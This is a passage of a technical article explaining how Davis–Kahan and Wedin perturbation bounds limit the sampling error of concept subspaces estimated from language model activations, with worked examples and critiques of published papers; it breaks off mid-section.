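# How sampling noise limits estimated concept subspaces: Davis–Kahan and Wedin bounds, resampling checks and false divergence

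## Concept subspaces, sampling noise and principal angles

A concept subspace is the span of a few directions in a neural network's activation space that researchers take to represent one concept or a family of related concepts, such as refusal, emotions or the days of the week. Researchers estimate it from a finite sample of texts, and another sample would give a somewhat different one. Matrix perturbation theory bounds how far the estimate can rotate away from the subspace that unlimited data would give. Chandler Davis and William Kahan published the central theorem for symmetric matrices in 1970, and Per-Åke Wedin published its counterpart for rectangular matrices in 1972.

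The activations come mostly from language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. In Google's Gemma 4 31B, which has 60 layers, each activation has 5,376 entries, according to *Gemotions*, a model card for a set of emotion vectors. Each activation is thus a point in a 5,376-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a vector of length one, and its inner product with an activation measures how far the activation extends in that direction.

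### Why some concepts need several directions

The simplest hypothesis is that a model represents each concept as a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found exceptions in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations for the seven days of the week lie in calendar order around a circle, as do those for the twelve months. A circle needs two dimensions, because projecting it onto a line makes days from opposite arcs overlap. Engels and colleagues call a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never occur together. The weekday circle comes much closer to meeting this definition than latitude and longitude, which would probably be reducible because each can vary without the other.

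Researchers now dispute whether the circle is a continuous ring. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations of Llama-3.1-8B around the circle in equal steps. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between, as if there were seven separate states. This objection does not apply to the plane that contains the circle. In their prompts that combined a clock time with a day, the first principal component mostly tracked the hour, and the second and third encoded the weekday.

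Other concepts get several directions just because one does not capture all their variation. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, gave each type of refusal or sycophancy two directions after finding that its structure was spread over more than one axis. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, needed 4 to 19 components, depending on the model, to explain 70% of the variance among the characters a model can play.

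### Two estimators

Most of this work uses one of two recipes, and sampling noise enters them at different points.

The covariance estimator works on individual texts or pairs of texts. Sharma and colleagues wrote matched pairs of prompts, one that elicits a behavior and one that suppresses it, and recorded the activation at the last token of each. They subtracted one activation from the other to get a contrast vector for each pair, stacked these vectors as the rows of a matrix, and subtracted the average row. They then kept the leading eigenvectors of the contrast vectors' covariance, which are the directions in which the contrasts vary most. Before the final fit, they also removed two directions tied to the model's overall decision to comply or refuse. Subtracting the average row removes the average contrast, which many researchers use by itself as the direction of a behavior, and leaves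 only the differences in contrast from pair to pair.

The concept-vector estimator averages the activations for each concept, then computes directions from those averages. For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onward, then over all stories for an emotion, and subtracted the mean across emotions to get one vector per emotion. If such vectors are the columns of a matrix, its leading left singular vectors span the concept subspace. Lu and colleagues used this approach for characters. They collected 1,200 responses for each of 275 roles, used an automated judge to discard responses that were out of character, and ran a principal component analysis on the resulting 377 to 463 role vectors.

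Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, computed both kinds of subspace on mathematics problems in eleven languages. Their concept-vector version averages all activations in each language and decomposes the eleven means. Eleven means differ in at most ten directions, so this subspace has at most ten dimensions, however many problems go into the averages. Their covariance version subtracts the mean over all translations of a problem from each of that problem's activations, rescales the remainders to length one, and takes the principal components. Across four models, the two subspaces captured a similar share of the difference between translations. On the grade-school test set, at the layer where the share was lowest, it was 24% to 45% for the means and 30% to 46% for the within-problem differences.

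A finite sample distorts the covariance matrix in the covariance estimator and each column separately in the concept-vector estimator, because each column is an average over finitely many texts.

### The population subspace and its estimate

If a researcher could draw unlimited texts from the same source, with the same prompt templates, model and layer, the covariance matrix of the activations would converge to a fixed matrix M\*, the population covariance. The k leading eigenvectors of M\* span the population subspace. The actual sample gives a different matrix M, whose k leading eigenvectors span the estimated subspace. The difference E = M − M\* is the perturbation. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2021) describes many statistical methods, from clustering to ranking, in the same way. An unobserved matrix contains the answer, the data provide a noisy version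 of that matrix, and the error depends on E and on the spectrum of M\*.

The bounds cover only this sampling error. If every refusal prompt follows one template, the template's quirks are part of the population subspace too, and more data of the same kind will not remove them. A small sampling error also doesn't show that the subspace represents the concept it is labeled with. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, estimated gender and profession subspaces in the language model BERT. Logistic regression and the concept-erasure method LEACE produced quite different subspaces for the same concept, yet a classifier could read the concept from either one as well as from the full activation. The classifier could still read much of the concept after the logistic-regression subspace was removed, but almost none of it after the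 LEACE subspace was removed.

Punglia and colleagues had a similar problem. After they projected out their language subspaces, a newly trained classifier still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time. In two of their four models, principal components computed without language labels captured slightly more of the translation difference than the subspace of language means did. With enough data, one could estimate any of these subspaces very precisely and still describe it wrongly.

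### Variances, norms and the eigengap

For n centered activation vectors x₁, …, xₙ, the sample covariance is the matrix

M = (1/n) (x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ).

The variance of the data along a direction v is vᵀMv. An eigenvector of M is a direction v that M scales without turning, so Mv = λv, and its eigenvalue λ is the variance along v. The k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the k-dimensional subspace that captures the most variance.

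Singular values extend the idea to rectangular matrices. A matrix A turns the unit sphere into an ellipsoid whose half-axis lengths are the singular values of A. If the rows of A are the n centered data vectors, the squared singular values divided by n equal the eigenvalues of the covariance, so a singular value decomposition and an eigendecomposition give the same subspace.

The operator norm ‖A‖ of a matrix A is its largest singular value, the most that A can stretch any unit vector. The Frobenius norm ‖A‖F is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries, or equivalently of its squared singular values. For a perturbation spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions, the Frobenius norm is about 32 times the operator norm (the square root of 1,000), so it matters which one a bound uses.

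The eigengap is the difference between the last eigenvalue kept and the first one dropped, λₖ − λₖ₊₁. For singular values, the corresponding difference is the singular-value gap. The three-direction example, which later sections also use, is an artificial case with a known answer. It consists of 2,000 independent Gaussian vectors in 1,000 dimensions. The population eigenvalues are 50, 20 and 4 for the three concept directions and 1 for each of the other 997. Keeping all three concept directions gives an eigengap of 4 − 1 = 3, while keeping only the first two gives 20 − 4 = 16. The third is a trailing direction, meaning a kept direction whose eigenvalue is close to those of the dropped directions. It belongs to the concept as much as the other two do, but including it shrinks the gap by a factor of more than five.

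### Angles between subspaces

Measuring how far an estimate has rotated requires a distance between subspaces. Comparing their basis vectors entry by entry does not work, because the same plane has infinitely many orthonormal bases. For example, listing two basis vectors in the opposite order would produce a large distance between a plane and itself.

A subspace can be represented by its projector, which is the same for every orthonormal basis of that subspace. If the columns of U form such a basis, the projector P = UUᵀ sends every vector to the nearest point in the subspace.

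Principal angles avoid it too, and they are easier to picture. The first principal angle, θ₁, is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is defined the same way, but using only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, which gives k angles θ₁ ≤ … ≤ θₖ. They can be computed without a search, because if the columns of U and V are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, the singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the principal angles.

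Researchers condense these angles into a single number in different ways. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, uses the average cosine. Sharma and colleagues use the average squared cosine. Perturbation theory uses sines. The sin-theta distance in the operator norm is the sine of the largest angle, and in the Frobenius norm it is the square root of the sum of squared sines. For two subspaces of equal dimension k with projectors P and Q, Chen and colleagues prove that

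‖P − Q‖ = sin θₖ

‖P − Q‖F² = 2 (sin²θ₁ + … + sin²θₖ).

The Frobenius identity follows from multiplying out the square. The trace of each projector is k, and the trace of PQ is the sum of the squared cosines, so the left-hand side equals 2k minus twice that sum. *Anchor PCA* (Seiter, Fries and colleagues, 2026) uses the same expansion to compare principal subspaces from different datasets. Each nonzero principal angle θ lies in its own plane, where P − Q has eigenvalues sin θ and −sin θ. Each sine therefore counts twice in the Frobenius norm, which explains the factor of 2, while the operator norm is the largest sine.

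Two planes in three dimensions are enough to check this by hand. The first plane is spanned by e₁ = (1, 0, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1, 0), and the second by e₁ and (0, cos 30°, sin 30°) ≈ (0, 0.866, 0.5). The planes share one direction and differ by 30 degrees in the other. With these bases, UᵀV is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.866, so the principal angles are 0 and 30 degrees.

The projector P has rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). The projector Q has rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 0.75, 0.433) and (0, 0.433, 0.25). The shared direction cancels in P − Q, leaving 0.25 and −0.25 on the diagonal and two off-diagonal entries of −0.433. The eigenvalues of P − Q are 0.5, −0.5 and 0, so its operator norm is 0.5, the sine of 30 degrees. The squared entries of P − Q add up to 0.0625 + 0.0625 + 0.1875 + 0.1875 = 0.5, which is twice sin² 30°.

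The same two planes have an average cosine of 0.93 and an average squared cosine of 0.875. Both averages look like near-agreement even though one of the two directions has turned by 30 degrees, because the shared direction raises them. The shared direction does not affect the largest sine.

### A nearly round ellipse has no definite long axis

Data with two variables can be drawn as a cloud of points in the plane. The eigenvectors of the covariance are the axes of the ellipse that fits the cloud, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them. A few more points will barely move the long axis if the ellipse is long and thin, but can turn it a long way if the ellipse is almost round.

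Chen and colleagues give an example of this with very small numbers. The population variances are 1 + ε horizontally and 1 − ε vertically, so the long axis is horizontal. A perturbation that changes no entry of the covariance matrix by more than ε can produce a matrix with 1 in both diagonal positions and ε in both others. The long axis of that ellipse runs at 45 degrees whether ε is one hundredth or one millionth, because the eigengap, 2ε, shrinks along with the noise. The same perturbation with ε = 0.01 turns the long axis of an ellipse with variances 4 and 1 by about 0.2 degrees. How far the noise can turn the axis depends on the size of E relative to the eigengap, and the Davis–Kahan theorem uses that ratio to bound the sine of the rotation. *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (Yu, Wang and Samworth, 2014) restated the theorem in terms of population eigenvalues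 alone.

Nearly round ellipses also occur in real activations. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), the first three principal components of 171 emotion vectors from Gemma explain 26.7%, 13.4% and 11.6% of the variance. The second component orders emotions by arousal, from serene to outraged. In the original study of Claude, arousal occupied a mixture of the second and third components that varied by layer. The layers may really differ, but noise alone could also produce this mixing if the two variances are nearly equal. An analyst who keeps two components of the Gemma vectors makes the cut between 13.4% and 11.6%, where the ellipse is nearly round. If the analyst keeps three, the second and third can swap without changing the subspace, and its stability depends on the gap between the third and fourth components.

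## How the Davis–Kahan theorem limits rotation by the eigengap

The Davis–Kahan theorem applies to any symmetric matrix and any symmetric perturbation. Davis published a first paper on the rotation of eigenvectors in 1963. Davis and Kahan published *Some new bounds on perturbation of subspaces* in 1969 and their full paper in 1970.

### The 1970 theorem and its mixed gap

Suppose that, in p dimensions, the population matrix M\* has eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λₚ and the sample matrix M has eigenvalues λ̂₁ ≥ … ≥ λ̂ₚ. An analyst keeps the k leading eigenvectors of M. Write ‖sin Θ‖F for the Frobenius sin-theta distance between the estimated and population subspaces, and θₖ for the largest principal angle. In the form that statisticians usually apply, the theorem requires

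δ = λₖ − λ̂ₖ₊₁ > 0

and then gives

sin θₖ ≤ ‖E‖ / δ  and  ‖sin Θ‖F ≤ ‖E‖F / δ.

The gap δ is mixed, because it runs from the last kept eigenvalue of the population matrix to the first dropped eigenvalue of the sample matrix. A line of algebra shows why. Let u be a kept eigenvector of M\*, with eigenvalue λ, and let w be a dropped eigenvector of M, with eigenvalue λ̂. Since E = M − M\*,

wᵀEu = wᵀMu − wᵀM\*u = (λ̂ − λ) wᵀu.

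The overlap wᵀu is the part of the true direction u that lies along w, a direction the analyst dropped. It equals one entry of the noise divided by a difference between two eigenvalues, one from each matrix, and this difference is always at least δ in size. The squared overlaps, summed over every kept u and every dropped w, equal the sum of the squared sines, which proves the Frobenius bound.

The theorem also covers a block of consecutive eigenvectors, from the r-th to the s-th. Here δ is the distance from the interval [λₛ, λᵣ] to the nearer of two half-lines, one running down from λ̂ₛ₊₁ and the other up from λ̂ᵣ₋₁. If r = 1, there is no upper half-line. Yu and colleagues define δ this way, but their published paper has the signs reversed in its conventions for the two ends of the spectrum. The weekday plane that Gupta and colleagues found in the second and third principal components is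 a block of this kind. It needs a gap on both sides because noise can mix it with the hour component above it or with the components below it.

The mixed gap is awkward to use because an analyst can compute λ̂ₖ₊₁ but not λₖ, and δ changes from sample to sample. It can be zero even when the population eigenvalues are far apart. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the variances along five axes are 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 in the population and 54, 37, 32, 23 and 21 in the sample. For the middle three eigenvectors, the population interval runs from 20 to 40. The fifth sample eigenvalue, 21, falls inside it, so δ = 0 and the theorem does not apply, although the population gaps are 10 on both sides.

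### A bound that needs only the population gap

Yu and colleagues removed the sample eigenvalues from the condition. For the k leading eigenvectors, whenever λₖ > λₖ₊₁,

‖sin Θ‖F ≤ 2 min(√k ‖E‖, ‖E‖F) / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁).

For a block in the middle of the spectrum, the denominator is the smaller of the population gaps at its two ends. The minimum in the numerator matters most in high dimensions. With noise spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions and k = 3 kept directions, √k ‖E‖ is about 18 times smaller than ‖E‖F.

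The proof measures how far the estimated directions are from being eigenvectors of M\*. Let the columns of V be the k leading eigenvectors of M, and let Λ and Λ̂ be the diagonal matrices of the k leading eigenvalues of M\* and M. Define the residual

R = VΛ − M\*V,

which would be zero if the columns of V were the leading eigenvectors of M\*. Because MV = VΛ̂ and M = M\* + E, the residual also equals

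R = EV − V(Λ̂ − Λ).

It thus has two parts, one from the noise acting on the estimated directions and one from the shift in the eigenvalues.

The first part, EV, has k columns, each of length at most ‖E‖, so its Frobenius norm is at most √k ‖E‖.

The second part requires Weyl's inequality, which limits the shift of every eigenvalue:

|λ̂ᵢ − λᵢ| ≤ ‖E‖.

For any unit vector v, the variances vᵀMv and vᵀM\*v differ by vᵀEv, which is at most ‖E‖ in size. The largest variance over all directions therefore changes by at most ‖E‖, and *Notes on matrix perturbation and Davis-Kahan sin(Θ) theorem* uses this argument to bound the shift in the first eigenvalue. The i-th eigenvalue is the largest number c for which some i-dimensional subspace has a variance of at least c in every direction, so the same argument shows that every eigenvalue shifts by at most ‖E‖, whatever the gap. The k shifts together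 contribute at most √k ‖E‖ to the residual norm ‖R‖F, which is at most 2√k ‖E‖ in total. Yu and colleagues get the alternative numerator, 2‖E‖F, from the Wielandt–Hoffman inequality, which bounds the square root of the sum of squared eigenvalue shifts by ‖E‖F.

The last step divides by the gap. Let z be a dropped eigenvector of M\*, with eigenvalue μ, and let vⱼ be the j-th column of V. The component of the residual's j-th column along z is

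zᵀ(λⱼvⱼ − M\*vⱼ) = (λⱼ − μ) zᵀvⱼ.

Here λⱼ is a kept population eigenvalue and μ a dropped one, so the factor λⱼ − μ is at least λₖ − λₖ₊₁. Squaring these components and adding them up over all z and j gives

(λₖ − λₖ₊₁) ‖sin Θ‖F ≤ ‖R‖F ≤ 2√k ‖E‖,

and dividing by the gap completes the proof.

A bound on the largest angle alone follows from the 1970 theorem. By Weyl's inequality, λ̂ₖ₊₁ is at most ‖E‖ above λₖ₊₁. The mixed gap is therefore at least the population gap minus ‖E‖, and if ‖E‖ is smaller than the population gap,

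sin θₖ ≤ ‖E‖ / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁ − ‖E‖).

If ‖E‖ is at most half the population gap, the denominator is at least half the gap, so

sin θₖ ≤ 2‖E‖ / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁).

If ‖E‖ is larger than that, the right-hand side exceeds 1 and the inequality is trivially true. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) relies on this form, which has no √k factor, in many of its proofs.

In the three-direction example, the gap for all three concept directions together is 3, so the last bound falls below 1 only if ‖E‖ is under 1.5 and guarantees an angle of 30 degrees or less only if ‖E‖ is at most 0.75. For the first two directions alone, the gap is 16 and the corresponding limits are 8 and 4.

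### Whether the factor of 2 is necessary

Yu and colleagues test their bound on two small examples. In one of them, M\* is diagonal with entries 3 and 1, and M has the same two eigenvalues but eigenvectors turned by a small angle whose sine is ε. With ε = 0.1, the leading eigenvector turns from (1, 0) to (0.995, 0.1), an angle of 5.7 degrees, and the perturbation is

E = [−0.02, 0.199; 0.199, 0.02],

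with a semicolon separating the rows. Its operator norm is 0.2. The population gap is 2, so the bound is 2 × 0.2 / 2 = 0.2, exactly twice the true sine. The 1970 theorem is exact here. The sample eigenvalues are still 3 and 1, so the mixed gap is also 2 and ‖E‖/δ = 0.1. The factor of 2 allows for a shift in the eigenvalues, and in this example they don't shift.

In the other example, the noise changes only the eigenvalues. The simplest case again starts from variances 3 and 1, but the sample variances along the same two axes are 2 − ε and 2, so the second axis now ranks first. An analyst who keeps one direction picks this axis, which is perpendicular to the correct one. The largest change in variance is 1 + ε, so the bound is 2(1 + ε)/2 = 1 + ε, while the true sine is 1. As ε shrinks to zero, the bound approaches the true sine, so no constant smaller than 2 would be valid for every perturbation.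 Yu and colleagues extend this to k kept directions in at least 2k dimensions. All k angles are then 90 degrees, the true distance is √k and the bound is √k(1 + ε).

For small noise, however, there is a tighter limit, which we can draw in two dimensions. Subtracting the average of the diagonal entries of a symmetric 2×2 matrix from both of them leaves a and −a on the diagonal and some number b in both off-diagonal positions, so the matrix corresponds to a point (a, b) in the plane. The point's distance from the origin is half the eigengap, and its angle from the horizontal is twice that of the leading eigenvector. Noise moves the point by at most ‖E‖. If ‖E‖ is less than half the gap, the point cannot reach the origin, and its angle changes by at most arcsin(2‖E‖/gap), so the eigenvector turns by at most half that. Once ‖E‖ reaches half the gap, the point can land on the origin, where the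 ellipse is a circle and has no long axis.

Davis and Kahan's sin 2Θ theorem gives the same limit in any number of dimensions. For the leading eigenvectors it implies sin 2θₖ ≤ 2‖E‖ / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁), which again uses only the population gap. If the noise is a quarter of the gap, this bound allows a rotation of up to 15 degrees. The variant by Yu and colleagues allows up to 30 degrees, and the 1970 sin Θ theorem combined with Weyl's inequality allows up to 19.5.

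Yu and colleagues considered the sin 2Θ theorem but set it aside. Angles of 10 and 80 degrees have the same value of sin 2θ, so the theorem alone cannot rule out an estimate that is nearly perpendicular to the truth. They wrote that the extra information needed to rule this out would typically be unavailable. For small noise, an argument used in Seelmann's *Notes on the sin 2Θ theorem* (2013) provides it. As the noise increases gradually from zero to E, the subspace starts at angle zero and moves continuously, so it cannot pass 45 degrees if the bound on sin 2θ stays below 1. For leading eigenvectors, this works whenever ‖E‖ is less than half the population gap. The variant of Yu and colleagues needs no such condition on the noise and directly bounds the sum over all the angles, so it is easier to use in a longer proof.

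### Constants for different arrangements of eigenvalues

Published versions of the theorem multiply ‖E‖ by 1, π/2, 2 or π, depending on which gap is in the denominator and where the kept eigenvalues lie relative to the dropped ones.

The constant 1 applies when some interval contains all the eigenvalues of one group and none of the other. This holds for the k leading eigenvalues, which all lie above the rest, and for a block in the middle with dropped eigenvalues on both sides. The thesis *Perturbation theory for spectral subspaces* calls the spectra subordinated in the first case and annular separated in the second.

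*Notes on matrix perturbation and Davis-Kahan sin(Θ) theorem* proves the operator-norm bound for such arrangements by shifting the eigenvalues. Subtracting the same multiple of the identity from M\* and M changes no eigenvectors. A suitable multiple places the kept population eigenvalues within some distance ρ of zero and the dropped sample eigenvalues at least ρ + δ from zero. Let X be the matrix of overlaps between the kept population directions and the dropped sample directions. Multiplying X by the dropped eigenvalues gives a matrix of norm at least (ρ + δ)‖X‖, and multiplying it by the kept ones gives one of norm at most ρ‖X‖. The difference between these products is a block of the noise, so that block has norm at least δ‖X‖, where ‖X‖ is the sine of the largest angle.

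No shift can do this when the two groups interleave, as when an analyst keeps the eigenvalues 4 and 2 and drops 3 and 1. The constant then rises to π/2, which *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (Tran and Vu, 2025) describes as optimal for the general theorem. Keeping the leading components never causes interleaving, but choosing components by how interpretable they look can, for example if the analyst keeps the first and third but not the second. The Frobenius norm avoids the problem because dividing the overlaps entry by entry works for any arrangement of the eigenvalues.

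Replacing the mixed gap with the population gap doubles each constant.

| Kept eigenvalues | Gap in the denominator | Constant in the operator norm |
|---|---|---|
| Leading ones, or one block of neighbors | Mixed | 1 |
| Leading ones, or one block of neighbors | Population | 2 |
| Interleaved with dropped ones | Mixed | π/2 |
| Interleaved with dropped ones | Population | π |

Tran and Vu also state the bound for leading eigenvectors with the constant π, because they derive it from the general case, but 2 is enough there. With either constant, guaranteeing a small rotation requires a gap much larger than ‖E‖. Tran and Vu calculate that the general theorem requires a gap of about 157‖E‖ to guarantee a sine of at most 0.01. For leading eigenvectors, the bound with the population gap minus ‖E‖ in its denominator requires a gap of 101‖E‖. Their paper derives sharper bounds for noise that is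 not aligned with the leading eigenvectors, as random noise usually isn't.

### Ties among the kept eigenvalues

None of these bounds depends on the gaps between kept eigenvalues. The k-dimensional subspace is well defined as long as λₖ > λₖ₊₁, even if some or all of the k leading eigenvalues are equal. Individual eigenvectors can be much less stable, because the denominator in the bound for the j-th eigenvector is the distance from λⱼ to the nearest other eigenvalue, which may also be a kept one.

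Suppose a three-dimensional covariance matrix has variances 10.01, 9.99 and 1 along the coordinate axes, and noise makes the first two variances exactly 10 and adds a covariance of 0.01 between them. This noise has an operator norm of only 0.014, but it turns each of the first two eigenvectors by 45 degrees. The bound for either one is 2 × 0.014 / 0.02 ≈ 1.4, which is too large to limit the rotation. The plane they span does not move. Its gap is 8.99, and its bound is about 0.003, or less than a fifth of a degree.

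To see why, it helps to split the noise into two parts, as *Perturbation theory for spectral subspaces* does. One part acts within the kept subspace and within the dropped one, and the other connects the two. Only the connecting part tilts the subspace, and the noise in this example has none. The part that acts within each subspace can still change which directions are kept by reordering the eigenvalues, as it did when the sample variances 2 − ε and 2 switched order. A sufficiently large gap at the cut prevents this.

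Yu and colleagues also bound the distance between the estimated and population basis vectors, but only after aligning them. For some orthogonal k×k matrix O, which rotates or reflects the estimated basis V within its own subspace, VO differs from the population basis by at most √2 ‖sin Θ‖F in the Frobenius norm. For a single vector, O is just a choice of sign. The alignment does not help an analyst who interprets one component by itself, such as the arousal component in Gemma's emotion vectors, because bounding that component's error requires gaps between its eigenvalue and those on both sides.

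### Comparing subspaces in a theory of concept hierarchies

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, had to handle ties that their theory predicts. They study "is-a" relations taken from the lexical database WordNet, such as "an owl is a bird" and "a bird is an animal". They assume that two words occur together more often the closer they are in the WordNet hierarchy. They then prove, for an idealized binary tree of words, that the leading eigenvectors of the co-occurrence matrix separate broad branches before narrow ones.

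In one example, "organism" branches into "plant" and "animal", then into "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish". The first eigenvector varies only with depth in the tree, and the second separates plants from animals. The third and fourth have equal eigenvalues because swapping the plant and animal branches leaves the tree unchanged. One of them could separate flowers from trees and the other birds from fish, but any rotation of this pair within the same plane would be equally valid. Real word statistics break the tie slightly, and the noise then determines which mixture of the two appears. The number of such ties grows exponentially with the depth of the tree.

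Nava and Wyart therefore compare whole subspaces. For trees of 15 words, they take the k leading eigenvectors of the theoretical matrix and of the matrix of inner products between the actual word vectors. They then compute g(k), the average squared cosine of the principal angles between the two subspaces. They use vectors from word2vec, an older method that learns one vector per word from co-occurrence, and the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, which the model uses to score each possible next token. For both, g(k) is well above a baseline with shuffled words, over up to 5,000 sampled trees per root word.

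This measure translates directly into sines, because g(k) = 1 − ‖sin Θ‖F² / k. Inserting the bound of Yu and colleagues gives

g(k) ≥ 1 − 4‖E‖² / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁)².

If the noise is a tenth of the eigengap at the cut, the average squared cosine is at least 0.96, even if some eigenvalues above the cut are equal.

The theorem supports comparing subspaces rather than individual eigenvectors, but it does not cover every value of k that Nava and Wyart use. Their summary score sums g(k) minus the chance level, k/15, over k from 1 to 15, and some of these values must separate tied eigenvalues. In the organism example, k = 3 includes only one of two directions with tied eigenvalues. One of the theoretical subspace's three directions is therefore arbitrary, so g(3) can be as low as 2/3 even with almost no noise. This probably affects the smoothness of the curve more than the comparison with shuffled words.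 A stricter test would use only values of k at which the theory predicts an eigengap.

Their appendix also mistakenly omits the factor of 2, stating the bound as ‖E‖ divided by the population gap for any noise smaller than the gap. The example in which two axes trade places contradicts this. With ε = 0.01, the gap is 2 and the noise is 1.01, so the stated bound would be about 0.5, but the leading eigenvector turns by 90 degrees. Restoring the factor of 2 fixes the statement and leaves the argument for comparing subspaces intact. The mistake seems easy to make. In the preprint of their paper, Yu and colleagues reported several instances in the literature where authors had used a population-gap version without justification.

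### When the bound exceeds 1

A sine is never larger than 1, and the Frobenius distance between two k-dimensional subspaces is never larger than √k, so a bound above these limits rules out nothing. The estimate may still be accurate. In the earlier example with variances 3 and 1, noise that adds 1.01 to both variances gives a bound of 1.01 on the sine, but the leading eigenvector does not move. Noise that changes the variances to 1.99 and 2 gives the same bound, but the leading eigenvector turns by 90 degrees. The bounds are equal because they depend only on the size of the noise and the gap, which are the same in both cases.

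Unlike the 1970 theorem, the variant of Yu and colleagues applies to the five-variance example, but its bound of 2 × 12.6 / 10 ≈ 2.5 exceeds the largest possible value for three directions, √3 ≈ 1.7. The estimated subspace is still exactly right, because the sample matrix has the same eigenvectors in the same order as the population matrix.

Yu and colleagues simulated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 Gaussian vectors in 200 dimensions. Ten population eigenvalues were 2 and the other 190 were 1. The median distance between the estimated and population subspaces was 1.80, out of a maximum of √10 ≈ 3.16. That corresponds to an average squared cosine of about 0.68, compared with 0.05 for a random ten-dimensional subspace, so the estimate was imprecise but clearly captured much of the signal. The median bound was 7.30 from their variant and 376 from the 1970 theorem, both above the maximum possible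 distance. In 25 datasets the 1970 theorem gave no bound, because sampling noise had raised the largest dropped eigenvalue to 2 or more and closed the mixed gap.

A better estimate of the covariance matrix can bring the bound back below its ceiling. Yu and colleagues repeated the simulation with 1,000 vectors in 2,000 dimensions and an estimator that shrinks covariances far from the matrix's diagonal toward zero. The median bound from their variant fell to 2.65 and rose only to 2.69 when they doubled the number of dimensions, while the Frobenius-norm bound from the 1970 theorem rose from 12.1 to 17.3. This estimator assumes the coordinates are ordered so that distant ones are nearly uncorrelated. The entries of a language model's activations have no such natural order, so the estimator would be hard to justify there.

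Other bounds use more information than the size of the noise. *Sharp error bounds for Ritz vectors and approximate singular vectors* (Nakatsukasa, 2018) gives such bounds for eigenvectors that numerical algorithms compute approximately. These bounds can be informative even when the sin θ theorem suggests that a vector might have no accuracy.

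## Wedin's theorem for subspaces built from noisy concept vectors

The Davis–Kahan theorem covers the covariance estimator, because a covariance matrix is symmetric. The concept-vector estimator instead takes the k leading left singular vectors of a d×m matrix M, whose columns are the d-dimensional vectors of m concepts. Each column is the average activation over texts that express its concept minus the average over texts that do not. As before, M\* is the population version of M, and E = M − M\*.

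Activations have thousands of coordinates and most studies compare tens or hundreds of concepts, so M is much taller than it is wide. A rectangular matrix has no eigenvectors, but each of its singular values σ comes with a pair of unit vectors u and v such that

Mv = σu  and  Mᵀu = σv.

The left singular vector u has d entries and is a direction in activation space. The right singular vector v has m entries, one weight for each concept. With emotion vectors, for example, v might give positive weights to excited emotions and negative weights to calm ones. The vector u would then be the direction along which activations for excited and calm emotions differ. Noise disturbs both vectors but can disturb u far more than v.

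The stacked-vector example, an artificial case with d = 4,096 coordinates and m = 20 concepts, illustrates the difference. M\* has three nonzero singular values, 400, 200 and 80, and the entries of E are independent Gaussians with variance 1. The largest singular value of such a noise matrix is close to √d + √m, so ‖E‖ is about 68.5, slightly below the smallest nonzero singular value of M\*.

### Doubling the matrix to make it symmetric

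A standard device turns any rectangular matrix into a symmetric one with d + m rows:

H(M) = [0, M; Mᵀ, 0].

The nonzero singular values of M are the positive eigenvalues of H(M). Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011) use this fact in one of their proofs in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*. Each nonzero singular value σ produces two eigenvalues, σ and −σ, whose eigenvectors are u stacked on top of v and u stacked on top of −v. For example, if M is the single column (3, 4), its singular value is 5, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = 1. Multiplying H(M) by (0.6, 0.8, 1) gives (3, 4, 5), which is 5 times the same vector. The other two eigenvalues are −5 and 0.

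We get a bound for M by applying the Davis–Kahan theorem to H(M) and keeping the 2k eigenvectors with eigenvalues ±σ₁, …, ±σₖ. They span the direct sum of the left and right subspaces, so the principal angles are the k left angles and the k right angles together. The dropped eigenvalues lie between −σₖ₊₁ and σₖ₊₁ and the kept ones lie outside that interval, so the theorem holds with constant 1. The noise H(E) has the same operator norm as E, and the gap is a gap between singular values.

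The result is Wedin's theorem. Conversely, Wedin's *Perturbation Bounds in Connection with Singular Value Decomposition* gives bounds that include Davis and Kahan's sin θ theorem as a special case.

### Two versions of the bound

Let the columns of U\* and V\* be the k leading left and right singular vectors of M\*, and let σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … be its singular values. Chen and colleagues state the theorem for ‖E‖ < σₖ − σₖ₊₁:

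max{dist(U, U\*), dist(V, V\*)} ≤ √2 max{‖EᵀU\*‖, ‖EV\*‖} / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁ − ‖E‖).

Here dist is the operator norm of the difference between the two bases after the best alignment. The √2 comes from this choice of distance, and the sine of the largest principal angle satisfies the same bound without the √2. The ‖E‖ in the denominator comes from using Weyl's inequality to replace a singular value of M with one of M\*.

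In the stacked-vector example, EV\* is a 4,096×3 matrix of independent noise with norm about 65.7. EᵀU\* is only 20×3, with norm about 6, so EV\* sets the numerator. The denominator is 80 − 0 − 68.5 = 11.5. The bound is about 8 for the distance and 5.7 for the sine, and neither rules anything out. The bound on the sine would fall below 1 only if the third singular value exceeded about 134. For the first direction alone, the gap is 400 − 200 = 200 and the bound limits the rotation to 29 degrees.

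Yu and colleagues also extended their variant to rectangular matrices. For either side,

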